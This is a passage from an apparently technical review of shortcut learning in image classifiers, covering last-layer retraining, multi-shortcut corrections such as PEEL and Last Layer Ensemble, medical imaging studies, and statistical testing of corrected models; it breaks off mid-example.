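The researchers then changed the blocks cumulatively, starting from the input. In one series, they trained more and more of the early blocks on clean data and the rest on skewed data. The fall in error shows where the network encodes the shortcut. In the other series, they swapped the two kinds of data, and the rise in error shows where the network loses core features. The table gives each block's share of the extra error for the ResNet-18 on Waterbirds.

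| Block | Encoding the shortcut | Losing core features |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| Second | 11.7% | 1.1% |
| Third | 18.9% | 0.5% |
| Fourth | 27.2% | 2.5% |
| Fifth | 35.4% | 28.6% |
| Last layer | 0.4% | 67.0% |

The last row supports last-layer retraining because it means that a last layer trained on clean data avoids about two thirds of the extra error, even when every earlier block has learned from skewed data. The error would be about 7% instead of 18%. Across the three datasets and four architectures, the last layer accounted for 67% to 88% of the loss. The rest comes from earlier blocks, and a new last layer can't recover it.

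The first column shows that the reverse arrangement works even better. If the first five blocks learn from clean data, training the last layer on skewed data does almost no harm, presumably because the earlier blocks pass it little background information.

The location also depended on the shortcut. The networks tended to encode watermarks in earlier layers than backgrounds. In CelebA, where gender was correlated with hair colour, about 60% of the encoding was in the block just before the last layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that corrections aimed at particular layers should be adapted to the dataset and the architecture. These results come from pretrained networks. In networks trained from scratch, the first layer played a larger part in encoding.

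### Retraining the last layer or the whole network

Kirichenko and colleagues' method for refitting the last layer is called deep feature reweighting, or DFR. The version that Alavi tested computes the features of some validation images and selects equal numbers of images from each group. It then fits a logistic regression to their features, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. It repeats this for 20 random selections and averages the results. Each image needs to pass through the network only once, so the method takes very little compute.

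Alavi also compared last-layer and full retraining on images with randomised shortcuts. One version retrained only the last layer of the ordinary network. The other retrained the whole network from its initial weights. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Images | Initial weights | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained | Whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds with background and watermark | ImageNet | 66.5% | 95.7% | 98.2% |
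| Waterbirds | ImageNet | 74.1% | 87.7% | 94.0% |
| UrbanCars | ImageNet | 20.0% | 89.1% | 94.1% |
| Cats and dogs with four shortcuts | Random | 0.0% | 19.0% | 71.3% |

Changing only the last layer of the pretrained networks achieved 68% to 93% of the improvement from full retraining. Tsoy and Konstantinov found a similar range, although they measured something different. Alavi concludes, as Kirichenko and colleagues did, that the main fault of such networks is in the last layer.

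Full retraining also made the networks less sensitive to the shortcut. On Waterbirds, Alavi replaced the background of each test image and counted how often the answer changed.

| Training on Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy | Answers changed by a new background |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.1% | 13.1% |
| DFR | 92.2% | 8.4% |
| Last layer, random backgrounds | 87.7% | 3.4% |
| Whole network, random backgrounds | 94.0% | 1.5% |

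DFR had a higher worst-group accuracy than the other last-layer method, but a new background changed its predictions more than twice as often. Part of its gain probably came from correcting a general bias toward predicting "landbird". Landbirds make up 77% of the training images, and balancing the groups also balances the two classes. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 74.1% to 92.9%, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 99.7% to 94.2%, as we would expect if the classifier had become more likely to predict "waterbird". DFR also reduced reliance on the background, but by less than one would infer from worst-group accuracy.

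Refitting the last layer can also change the response to untargeted factors. It replaces w with new weights w′, so the response to any direction u becomes w′·u instead of w·u, and no response is guaranteed to stay the same. Suppose refitting on the balanced data in the earlier example gives w′ = (0, 2). Both corrections eliminate the response to the shortcut, but refitting raises the response to u = (0.6, 0.8) from 1.4 to 1.6, whereas projection lowered it to 0.8.

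Li and colleagues compared four methods on UrbanCars. Last-layer retraining with labels for one shortcut did the least harm on the other shortcut, but it also reduced the gap for the labelled shortcut the least.

### What a new last layer cannot repair

Last-layer retraining failed on the cats and dogs. Worst-group accuracy averaged 19.0% across the five seeds, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points. Alavi's explanation is that these networks, which had no pretraining, never learned to represent the animal.

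The last layer receives only the features φ(x). If a cat and a dog with the same patch, tint, border and grating produce the same features, they get the same score whatever the last layer's weights are, so the score can depend only on those four shortcuts.

Such a rule can't exceed 50% accuracy in its worst group. For any group, there is an opposite group in which every shortcut points the other way relative to the label. The two groups contain the same shortcut patterns with opposite labels, so whenever the rule is right about a pattern in one group, it is wrong about that pattern in the other. Their accuracies add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or lower.

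The results are consistent with this limit. DFR reached 43.6% on the same networks, although it used validation images in which all four shortcuts varied at random. The uncorrected networks never predicted the new animal when a cat was replaced with a dog, or the reverse, and the shortcuts still matched the original label. Full retraining reached 71.3%, so the photographs did contain enough information to do better.

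A score of 19.0% is well below chance, so the retrained last layers must still have relied partly on the shortcuts. Retraining started from the uncorrected weights, and 30 passes through the data may not have been enough to remove that reliance.

Despite the failure, some information about the animal could remain in earlier layers, or in a form that a weighted sum can't use. Pretraining also may not explain the whole difference from the bird networks, because the cat and dog images are much smaller, have four shortcuts instead of two, and show animals that are harder to recognise. Retraining the last layer of a pretrained network on the same cats and dogs would show how much of the difference pretraining explains.

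Full retraining can repair the representation because it changes φ as well as w. Changing φ also lets the network learn a shortcut it had barely used before, as happened with the faint grating in one of Alavi's networks. A frozen network can give more weight to a grating its features already detect, but it can't learn to detect a new one.

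## Can several shortcuts be corrected at once without the shift?

Developers can correct several known shortcuts at once without making any of them more harmful. The best methods bring all three gaps in UrbanCars close to zero, but most of them need someone to identify the shortcuts through a list, labels or image edits. A shortcut that nobody identified can still cause more errors after the correction than before.

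### One output layer for each augmentation

Augmentations aimed at different shortcuts can interfere with each other. For example, style transfer can make a watermark stand out more. Li and colleagues designed Last Layer Ensemble to avoid this interference.

All images go through one network that computes features, and several output layers use those features. One output layer learns from unaltered images, and each of the others learns from images with one kind of augmentation. A further layer estimates which augmentation, if any, an image resembles. These estimates set the weight of each output layer:

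$$f(x)=\sum_d \hat P(d\mid x)\,f_d(x).$$

Here $f_d$ is the output layer for augmentation d, and $\hat P(d\mid x)$ is the estimated probability that image x shows that kind of change. If a photograph has a watermark, the output layer trained on watermarked photographs should have the most influence.

The layer that makes these estimates has to detect the shortcuts, so training it might make the shared features represent them more strongly. To prevent this, the researchers don't let its training change those features.

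For UrbanCars, they swapped backgrounds and companion objects between the two types of car.

| UrbanCars | Ordinary training | Last Layer Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on data like the training set | 97.6% | 96.7% |
| Background gap | −15.3 | −2.1 |
| Object gap | −11.2 | −2.7 |
| Gap when both mislead | −69.2 | −5.9 |

All three gaps narrowed, and accuracy on familiar images fell by less than one percentage point. When both shortcuts were misleading, accuracy rose from 28.4% to 90.8%.

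On ImageNet, the researchers combined their watermark, texture and background augmentations. They also tested simpler versions of the method to see which parts mattered.

| Training on ImageNet | Watermark gap | Carton gain | Texture gap | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −25.40 | +30 | −69.43 | −5.19 |
| One output layer for all augmentations | −6.71 | +18 | −66.81 | −5.08 |
| Several output layers with equal weights | −17.77 | +36 | −66.45 | −4.81 |
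| Full method | −6.18 | +10 | −61.20 | −3.82 |

The full method reduced the texture and background gaps more than the augmentations aimed at those shortcuts alone. It did slightly worse on the watermark gap than watermark augmentation alone, which reached −5.78. Accuracy on normal photographs hardly changed. The method also narrowed every gap for two larger pretrained transformers, while lowering accuracy by about 0.1 points or less.

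When the output layers were weighted equally, the watermark gap was almost three times as large as with the full method. Some of the output layers presumably still rely on the watermark, and the full method works by giving them little weight when a watermark appears. It does not protect in this way against a change for which it has no output layer. The developer has to know the number and type of shortcuts, but not which images contain them.

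### Using labels for several shortcuts

Medical images often come with many labels. A photograph of the retina, for example, may be labeled with the camera type and the patient's age, sex and medical history. Correcting for all of them would divide the data into very small groups. Zheng and Makar showed in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal* (2022) that correcting for a subset of the labels is sufficient.

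The subset consists of factors that directly affect the image and are correlated with the diagnosis. Camera quality can be one, because it changes how the photograph looks. A diet high in sugar can lead to diabetic eye disease, but it probably has no other effect on the photograph, so it gives a network nothing extra to use. "Sufficient" therefore doesn't mean that a developer can leave some visible shortcuts uncorrected. Alavi's condition for stopping early does allow that, provided the object outweighs the remaining shortcuts.

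Zheng and Makar select the subset with two statistical tests. A label has to help predict the diagnosis when the other labels are known, and it has to be detectable in the image when the diagnosis and the other labels are known. Such tests are unreliable on raw pixels, so the researchers first train a network to predict the labels from the image and then test its predictions. An image with diagnosis y and shortcut values v then gets the training weight

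$$u=\frac{P(y)\,P(v)}{P(y,v)},$$

which removes the correlation between the diagnosis and the shortcuts. A penalty also discourages features that reveal the shortcuts.

In one experiment, researchers gave bird photographs two visible shortcuts, the background and small black patches, and added ten labels that had no effect on the image. Their method picked the right two labels in all ten simulations, while tests on the raw pixels did so in only one. The resulting classifier also did better than the alternatives when the researchers reversed the correlations.

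The method assumes that every shortcut is labeled and that the training data contain every combination of shortcut and class. Rare combinations cause difficulty even with two shortcuts. In UrbanCars, the formula would give a weight of about 181 to each of the roughly 20 training images in which both shortcuts mislead, compared with 0.5 for images in which both help. With a third shortcut of the same strength, all three would mislead in only about one of the 8,000 images.

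*Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi, 2025) introduces Generalized Multi-Bias Mitigation (GMBM), which also needs a label for every shortcut but corrects the network's features instead of reweighting the images. In the first of its two stages, a separate network learns to recognise each shortcut, and GMBM adds these networks' features to the main network's. This presumably reduces the training benefit of representing the shortcuts in the main network itself.

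The second stage takes the extra features away and trains the main network a little longer with the penalty

$$\lambda\sum_j\big(\nabla_h L\cdot l_j\big)^2.$$

Here h denotes the main network's features, L is the loss, and $l_j$ is the part of shortcut j's features at right angles to h. The penalty is large when a small movement in a shortcut's direction would change the loss. A penalty of this kind discourages reliance on a shortcut but can't guarantee that no reliance remains, although the paper describes the result as provable invariance.

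One test used handwritten digits in which the digit colour and background colour each matched the class in 99% of training images. On test images without these correlations, accuracy was 25.5% with ordinary training, 69.5% with the best earlier method and 74.6% with GMBM. Another test used photographs of people, with sports and kitchen objects as shortcuts for gender. Accuracy on images with misleading objects rose from 64.6% to 83.9% for sports objects and from 67.4% to 82.4% for kitchen objects. An earlier method did slightly better on kitchen objects, at 83.1%.

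Neither labelled shortcut became more harmful in these photographs. But the researchers don't report how much these accuracies varied between runs, and they tested only shortcuts the method had labels for.

### Edits based on what the classifier currently uses

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) doesn't require the shortcuts to be identified in advance. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) use an image generator to alter a photograph until the classifier changes its answer. A person or another model, called the "teacher", then judges whether the true class has changed too.

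Suppose the generator adds make-up to a photograph and the classifier's prediction switches from "not blond" to "blond". The person's hair hasn't changed colour, so CFKD adds the altered photograph to the training set with the label "not blond". It then retrains the classifier and repeats the process.

This approach could in principle catch a shift to another shortcut, because the edits follow whatever the classifier currently uses. The paper says CFKD scales to several shortcuts, but it evaluates only one shortcut in each of its five datasets, so the reported results don't test this.

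The gains on those single shortcuts were large. Average accuracy over the four groups rose from 51.3% to 79.6% for recognising smiles in photographs with a misleading copyright tag, and from 55.3% to 78.7% for detecting cancer in tissue images from different hospitals. Another method reached 81.3% on the tissue images.

Most of the experiments used a teacher model trained on data without the misleading correlation, which a developer would seldom have. In a simpler test with squares, a human teacher also improved the classifier, while a teacher that answered at random reduced its performance to chance. The results also depended on the image generator, as three alternatives brought no improvement on the tissue images.

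### The PEEL loop

Alavi's procedure, PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn), checks for remaining shortcuts after each correction. It works as follows:

1. The developer lists edits that should not change the label, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark.
2. PEEL applies each edit to images outside the training set and measures the average change in the logit margin. It keeps the edits that move the margin significantly more than harmless ones, such as mirroring the image.
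3. An audit checks 50 examples of each remaining edit. PEEL drops an edit if four or more examples changed the object itself.
4. PEEL retrains the network from its initial weights, applying the remaining edits at random to the training images.
5. It tests the new network in the same way and stops when no edit on the list moves the margin more than the harmless ones.

A second version, MD-PEEL, finds its own candidate shortcuts using language models. These compare photographs that the classifier labels wrongly or with low confidence to those it labels with high confidence. If the difficult landbirds often appear by the sea, for example, the models might list the background as a candidate.

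Repeating the test can reveal a shortcut that the first round missed. In one run on Waterbirds-2S, Alavi's name for the bird dataset with background and watermark shortcuts, MD-PEEL confirmed only the background at first. It confirmed the watermark after retraining, and correcting both raised worst-group accuracy from 93.5% to 98.1%.

### Results with exact and generated edits

MD-PEEL can make exact edits when a dataset's creators built the images from separate parts. For other images, it has to use an image generator. The table shows worst-group accuracy and, for comparison, includes last-layer retraining (DFR) on images with group labels.

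| Training | Waterbirds-2S | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.5% | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% |
| PEEL, exact edits | 98.2% | 94.0% | 94.1% | not possible |
| MD-PEEL, exact edits | 98.0% | 93.5% | 94.1% | not possible |
| MD-PEEL, generated edits | 78.9% | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% |
| DFR with group labels | 89.6% | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% |

With exact edits, PEEL reduced the network's reliance on both shortcuts in UrbanCars at once. The background gap shrank to −0.5 and the object gap to −2.1. Replacing the background changed 1.0% of the network's answers, down from 22.9%, and replacing the companion object changed 0.3%, down from 18.0%. These gaps aren't directly comparable with those of Last Layer Ensemble, because Alavi rebuilt the dataset and the ordinary network started with smaller gaps.

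PEEL also worked on larger pretrained networks. Alavi tested six on Waterbirds-2S, including two versions of CLIP. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 54.7% to 85.4% with ordinary training and from 97.1% to 99.4% with PEEL.

These conditions are favourable because the list of edits already included the right ones. Even MD-PEEL, when it used exact edits, only had to match its suggestions to the benchmark's own editing operations.

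Generated edits were much less effective, mainly because many failed to change the shortcut. None of the editors could reliably add or remove a watermark, so the correction for Waterbirds-2S covered only the background. Alavi used image generators from 2022, and newer ones might do better.

A shift reappeared in UrbanCars with generated edits. In the first set of runs, the object gap narrowed from −10.1 to −2.8, but the background gap widened from −8.3 to −12.1. The edits were meant to replace the background, but they changed the companion object more often than the type of background. The network therefore relied much less on the object, which probably explains the wider background gap.

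On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender, MD-PEEL did slightly worse than ordinary training. In the first run, one proposed edit correctly targeted gender, but the audit rejected it because it seemed to have changed the person's hair colour or identity in 11 of the 33 examples checked. The two remaining edits involved beards and sports stadiums, and worst-group accuracy fell to 35.0%. In the other two runs, no edit passed both the test and the audit, so the procedure returned the ordinary network.

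### When an edit changes the object

Suppose an editor replaces the background of a landbird photograph but also turns the bird into a waterbird. The label is still "landbird", so the network learns from this image to rely less on the bird's appearance. If the photograph also has the usual watermark for landbirds, the network learns to rely on the watermark instead.

Alavi tested this by replacing some of the birds with birds of the other class and keeping the original labels. With only the background covered, swapping the birds in 5% of the edited images lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%.

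The linear model of votes shows why a few bad edits can matter so much. If the core feature matches the label in a proportion p of the images, and a proportion δ of the edits reverse it, the match falls to p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ. The classifier gets every group right only if

$$\delta<\frac{p-\sigma(R)}{2p-1},\qquad \sigma(R)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-R}},$$

where R is the sum of the uncovered shortcuts' votes.

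In the earlier example, the bird matched the label in 90% of images and the watermark matched it in 85%. With only the background covered, σ(R) is 0.85, so the proportion of bad edits has to stay below 0.05/0.8, or 6.25%. Covering the watermark too raises this limit to 50%, because the model then has no shortcut left to use instead of the bird.

Deep networks followed this theory only loosely. For the birds with the background covered, Alavi's predicted limit of 10% was too high. A calculation revised after the experiment to allow for the smaller number of waterbirds gave 3%. On cats and dogs, accuracy fell gradually, without a sharp threshold.

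The training penalty for giving different answers to the original and edited images can make the damage from bad edits worse, because it also applies when an edit has replaced the bird. When the edits covered both shortcuts and 10% of them were bad, worst-group accuracy was 96.9% without the penalty and 85.9% with it.

Automatic checks can miss these errors. Alavi tested another method, which trains a network to create edits and uses CLIP to filter them. CLIP accepted 79% of the edits that had altered the animal in the cat and dog photographs, and 92% of those that had altered the bird. The method did not clearly improve on ordinary training. With a perfect check in place of CLIP, it found almost no useful edits.

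### What PEEL's certificate covers

PEEL also produces a certificate, which is an upper limit on the network's error rate on edited images. The reasoning is that a network can get a correctly edited image wrong only if it got the original wrong or if the edit changed its answer. Leaving out the allowances for sampling error, the limit is

$$\text{error on originals}+\frac{\text{share of answers changed by edits}}{1-\text{share of bad edits}}.$$

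For example, the limit is 5.3% if the network gets 2% of the originals wrong, an edit changes 3% of its answers, and up to 10% of the edits are bad. With several kinds of edit, the certificate uses the highest limit. The images and the audit have to be new because PEEL has already used the earlier ones to choose its edits.

The limit held in all 20 tests on birds, but it was loose, at 7.8% to 8.9% compared with a measured error of 1.6% to 1.8%.

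The certificate doesn't cover shortcuts missing from the list of edits, groups in which a shortcut always misleads, or images with several edits at once. In one simulation, making either of two shortcuts misleading alone changed about a fifth to a quarter of the answers, but making both misleading caused an error every time.

It also assumes that the check for bad edits doesn't favour edits that leave the network's answer unchanged. When a simulated check rejected 90% of the good edits that changed the answer, the true error exceeded the limit in 98% of trials.

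### Why the data cannot identify the remaining shortcuts

Training images and their labels alone cannot show which factors are shortcuts. Alavi proves this for a simple two-feature case, and the idea also appears in earlier work by Lin and colleagues.

Suppose that most photographs labelled "land" show a landbird on land, and most labelled "water" show a waterbird on water. The same training data could arise whether the label refers to the bird or to the habitat. For a landbird on water, the right answer is "land" if the label refers to the bird and "water" if it refers to the habitat. Any answer a classifier gives is right under exactly one of these meanings, so its accuracy on such conflicting images can't exceed 50% under both.

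Choosing between the two cases requires further information or assumptions, such as a list of edits that should not affect the label. One method in Alavi's comparison, ShortcutProbe, needed only ordinary class labels on images outside the training set. It raised worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from 20.0% to 88.5% and kept all three gaps between −2.9 and −3.3. But the two shortcuts did not predict the label in those extra images, so the images provided useful information beyond their class labels.

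ShortcutProbe also worked well on CelebA, scoring 82.4%, but did not improve results on two sets of dog photographs with misleading locations. Its assumptions about what a shortcut looks like seem to suit some datasets better than others.

PEEL can also leave dangerous shortcuts in place. Alavi gave it edits for only four of the eight artificial marks in the cat and dog photographs. Accuracy fell by 41.8 points on images where only the other four marks were misleading, about as much as in the earlier experiment. The final networks classified 99.1% of familiar images correctly, but none of the images in the worst group.

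## What should be tested before a single correction is trusted?

Anyone planning to use a corrected model should first test how it responds to other image factors that will vary in use, and compare those responses with the uncorrected model's. A successful correction shows only that the model relies less on the targeted shortcut in images like the ones tested.

A classifier trained to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays can learn to detect chest drains instead. Doctors often treat the condition with these tubes, which are visible on the X-ray. According to *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that one network had an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them. AUROC, also called AUC, measures how well a model's scores separate two groups, and guessing gives 0.5.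 The patients without drains matter most because many of them haven't been treated yet.

Suppose the developer corrects for drains and the classifier does much better on patients without them. This is a good reason to prefer the corrected classifier for such patients, as long as they otherwise resemble the patients in the test. The improvement doesn't show how the corrected classifier responds to a pacemaker, a different scanner or the patient's age.

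### What medical studies test after a correction

*FairLLaVA* (Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) did check the attributes it had not corrected for. The researchers trained a language model to write reports on chest X-rays, with a penalty that discourages it from representing a patient's race, age or gender internally. Some versions had the penalty for only one attribute, but the researchers measured all three.

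The table shows the gap in RadGraph-F1 between the best-served and worst-served groups, so lower is better. RadGraph-F1 compares the findings in the model's report with those in the reference report. Each comparison between groups holds the other two attributes fixed.

| Model | Race gap | Age gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad, an existing model | 3.59 | 10.38 | 1.17 |
| Corrected for race | 2.98 | 9.06 | 1.41 |
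| Corrected for age | 4.12 | 8.17 | 1.61 |
| Corrected for gender | 2.89 | 9.29 | 1.18 |
| Corrected for all three | 3.26 | 7.33 | 1.08 |

The model corrected for age had a smaller age gap than LLaVA-Rad but larger race and gender gaps. LLaVA-Rad is a separate model, and other differences in training could explain part of this, so comparing the corrected models with each other is fairer. The race gap was more than a point wider after the age correction than after either of the other single corrections.

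The results were milder on GREEN, a second measure based on clinically significant errors. The age-corrected model had about the same race gap as LLaVA-Rad (6.37 versus 6.30) and a smaller gender gap (3.03 versus 3.54). The groups are also small. Three age groups, two genders and five racial categories make 30 combinations, with an average of only about 80 of the roughly 2,500 test images in each. Chance differences between groups this small make the gap between the best and the worst look larger than it is. Correcting for all three attributes was the only option that narrowed every gap on both measures.

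Tests like this are uncommon, and many studies of corrections in medical imaging look at one factor at a time. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared corrections on three datasets with one misleading factor each. In one, the patient's sex matched the diagnosis of fluid around the lungs in 95% of training X-rays. On test images with that correlation reversed, rebalancing the training data raised AUROC from 0.46 to 0.84. These results cover only the diagnosis and the patient's sex.

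*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) focuses its experiments on chest drains alone. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, varied patients' sex and age in separate experiments, and they warn that balancing one attribute may leave other sources of bias in place. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, corrected for age, sex, body mass index, race and pacemakers one at a time, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

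### Listing the factors

Testing starts with a list of factors that could vary where the model will be used. For close-up photographs of skin, *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) describes dark circular borders, hair, rulers, surgical ink in several colours, reflections and gel. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) adds factors from other medical images, including the hospital, the scanner's manufacturer and the markers that show left and right on an X-ray.

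Some factors are invisible to people. For example, networks can predict a patient's race from several types of medical image in which human experts see no sign of it. To test such factors, the developer needs patient records as well as the images.

The tests should also cover anything the correction itself may have altered. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) describes a method that edits X-rays to hide the patient's age and sex. In the paper's examples, the convolutional version visibly distorted a classifier's disease probabilities for the edited images, while the vision transformer version hardly changed them.

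A correction can also spread a shortcut. *CAMEO* (2026) outlines the skin lesion using the parts of a photograph that a classifier responds to, then uses the outline to create new training images. But the classifier also responds to a ruler in the corner of many photographs. Unless the developer removes the ruler first, it becomes part of the outline and then of every new image.

Most factors on a long list will probably be harmless. *MedQA-MM* (2026), which concerns medical questions with images, audited 1,347 possible cues from devices and materials, confirmed nine as shortcut risks, and classed another 48 as borderline.

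### Setting limits before testing

Next, before seeing the results, the developer decides how much change is acceptable for each factor. One limit might be that accuracy must not fall by more than two points in any group. Different measures of the same model can disagree, so a developer who sets the limits afterwards may be tempted to pick the most flattering measure.

Bhosale and colleagues' results show how easily this could happen. Their combined score divides overall performance by one plus the gap. The age-corrected model scored better than LLaVA-Rad for gender on this measure, at 15.05 compared with 9.24, yet its gender gap in the table is wider. The combined score and the gap in the table are based on different patient groupings, but a combined score can also rise just because the reports are better overall.

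In *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, researchers corrected a pneumonia classifier that gave too many false alarms for female patients. The correction reduced that disparity and helped the classifier catch more true cases. But detection improved more for men, so the gap in missed cases between men and women widened. A developer who had set a limit only for false alarms would have approved the corrected model. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends choosing subgroups beforehand, then checking clinically relevant error rates in each and whether predicted probabilities match actual frequencies.

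The limits can differ between groups. The hospital might accept a small loss of accuracy on patients who already have a drain, since someone has usually diagnosed them. It should accept only a much smaller loss on patients without one.

### When ignoring the background does harm

A change in sensitivity can also be harmless or even useful, and the limits should allow for this. A correction that works as intended can still do harm if the factor the model now ignores is sometimes useful. For example, a model corrected to ignore backgrounds can no longer use the surrounding office to recognise a white blur on a desk as a keyboard.

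Ying, Hase and Bansal measured this trade-off in *Adaptive Contextual Perception* (2023). They pasted objects from ten classes onto coloured backgrounds or photographs of scenes, with each class usually on its own background. One test set paired clear objects with the wrong backgrounds. The other kept the usual backgrounds but degraded the objects with blur, fog and similar effects. The table shows accuracy.

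| Training | Colours: background misleads | Colours: object unclear | Scenes: background misleads | Scenes: object unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.1% | 95.2% | 35.4% | 71.9% |
| Group DRO | 40.9% | 90.6% | 34.2% | 68.2% |
| Fish | 41.1% | 92.7% | 36.9% | 71.3% |
| Ying and colleagues' method | 43.0% | 92.0% | 36.8% | 73.9% |

On coloured backgrounds, group DRO gained 11.8 points when the background was misleading but lost 4.7 points when the object was unclear. Fish, another method meant to make networks rely on the object, had a similar effect. On scene backgrounds, group DRO did worse on both tests.

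Across 170 networks for each dataset, accuracy on the two tests had a correlation of −0.94 for colours and −0.88 for scenes. These correlations probably overstate how closely the two accuracies are linked in general, because 110 of the networks in each set came from the researchers' own method. They deliberately varied how much that method trained on random backgrounds versus backgrounds without objects.

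A direct intervention provides stronger evidence for the trade-off, although the effect was small. Ying and colleagues shrank the background features in ordinary networks and refitted the last layer. In the scene images, accuracy rose by 0.35 points when the background was misleading and fell by 0.92 points when the object was unclear.

The test with unclear objects overstates how useful the background is, because the background always matches the object. In practice it would sometimes be wrong, so the right balance depends on how often unclear objects and unusual backgrounds will appear. With scenes, the researchers' own method did better than ordinary training on both tests, so the trade-off can sometimes be avoided.

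*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) notes that forcing a model to ignore a factor can remove a shortcut, suppress legitimate information, or do both. Older adults are at greater risk of pneumonia, as Jabbour and colleagues point out, so signs of age on an X-ray can be useful evidence if that relationship holds at other hospitals.

### Testing the same images before and after

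The developer then edits one factor at a time and records how each edit changes the old and new models' scores. For example, when Weng and colleagues removed a pacemaker from one X-ray, a classifier's predicted probability of heart disease fell from 0.80 to 0.19. Running a corrected model on the same two images would show whether its response to the pacemaker had changed.

The edits need the usual checks that they changed only the intended factor, and *MedQA-MM* discards any image that can't be edited safely.

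*RoentMod* (2025) used an image generator to add one disease at a time to healthy chest X-rays, and recorded how existing models changed their predictions for every other disease. Each added disease changed all the other predictions. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the prediction for hernia. Some of these changes may be reasonable, because diseases occur together. A developer could make a table of these changes before and after a correction and compare the two.

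A model can hold information about a factor without using it to make predictions, so checking whether the factor can be read from the model's internal features doesn't answer the question, even though that check is easier. After Müller and Berens rebalanced their data, a simple classifier could still identify a patient's sex from the features meant for diagnosis with 67% accuracy. A method that also penalised this overlap reduced the figure to 54%, close to guessing, but the two models had nearly the same AUROC on the reversed test, 0.84 and 0.85.

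The developer should also report accuracy for every group, since the worst group can improve while another declines. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* warns that correcting for one attribute can miss problems where attributes intersect, and cites evaluations that found particularly severe underdiagnosis at those intersections. Group results don't identify the cause of a failure. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) explains that a model might fail on a group because of one misleading cue, several cues, or a lack of evidence for the right answer. Edits help to distinguish these causes, and they can also show whether the model weighs a factor differently or has only lost support from the old shortcut.

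### How many images are enough?

Results for rare factors are often too uncertain to use. ImageNet-X has only 45 validation images whose top factor is "brighter". If a model gets 80% of them right, the standard error of that figure is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{45}}\approx 0.06,$$

or 6 percentage points. The usual 95% margin of error is about twice that, so the model's accuracy on such images in general could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 92%. For pose, which is the top factor in 15,031 images, the standard error is only 0.3 points.

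Testing both models on the same images makes the comparison more precise, because images that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other. Suppose accuracy on 1,000 images falls from 80% to 77%. If the two models had seen different images, the margin of error for the change would be about ±3.6 points, and the fall could be due to chance. But suppose they saw the same images, and the new model got 50 wrong that the old one got right and 20 right that the old one got wrong. The standard error of the change is then

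$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}\approx 0.008,$$

where b = 50, c = 20 and n = 1,000. The margin shrinks to ±1.6 points, so the fall is very unlikely to be chance.

Jabbour and colleagues had a test set of only 111 patients. In the age experiment, the correction raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84, but the 95% intervals (0.54–0.77 and 0.73–0.92) overlapped. When they compared the two models on the same 1,000 random resamples of the patients, the improvement appeared significant.

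Even with paired comparisons, a very small sample can miss a large drop in accuracy. With 45 images, even if every changed answer is for the worse, at least six must change, a loss of 13 percentage points, before the result is significant at the 5% level.

### Allowing for many tests

At the 5% level, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. Testing all sixteen ImageNet-X factors therefore produces 16 × 0.05 = 0.8 false alarms on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is

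$$1-0.95^{16}\approx 56\%.$$

The Bonferroni correction is a simple remedy that divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with sixteen factors a result has to reach the 0.3% level. This makes real changes harder to detect. In the sample of 45 images, ten answers would now have to change for the worse, a loss of 22 points. Another option is to treat the first round as a search and retest any suspicious factors on new images.

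It is also a mistake to treat a result that isn't statistically significant as evidence of safety. The developer should compare the whole margin of error with the limit. If the limit is a loss of two points and the estimated loss is 0.5 ± 1, the model passes. If the estimate is 0.5 ± 12, the test is inconclusive, and the developer needs to test more images or avoid using the model on such cases.

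### Repeating the training

Adding test images doesn't reduce chance differences between training runs, which can be large. In one of Müller and Berens's experiments, an artificial filter on retinal scans predicted the disease in the training data, and this relationship was reversed in the test data. Over five training runs on different portions of the data, the uncorrected network had an average AUROC of 0.74 with a standard deviation of 0.15.

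Training both versions with several seeds shows whether the correction tends to cause a change. With five independent runs and a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of the average is about 0.07. But the hospital will use one network, which could respond to a factor even if the networks don't on average. The developer therefore has to test that network, and test it again if anyone retrains it.

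### Editing several factors at once

Editing one image factor at a time can miss shortcuts that substitute for each other. Suppose a skin classifier has learned to treat both rulers and ink as signs of cancer. A positive score means "malignant", and the lesion itself adds 1. In the first version of the classifier, the ruler and the ink each add 2 if present and subtract 2 if absent. In the second, the score rises by 2 if at least one of them is present and falls by 2 if neither is.

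| Marks in the photograph | Each mark counts separately | One mark is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler and ink | +5 | +3 |
| Ink only | +1 | +3 |
| Ruler only | +1 | +3 |
| Neither | −3 | −1 |

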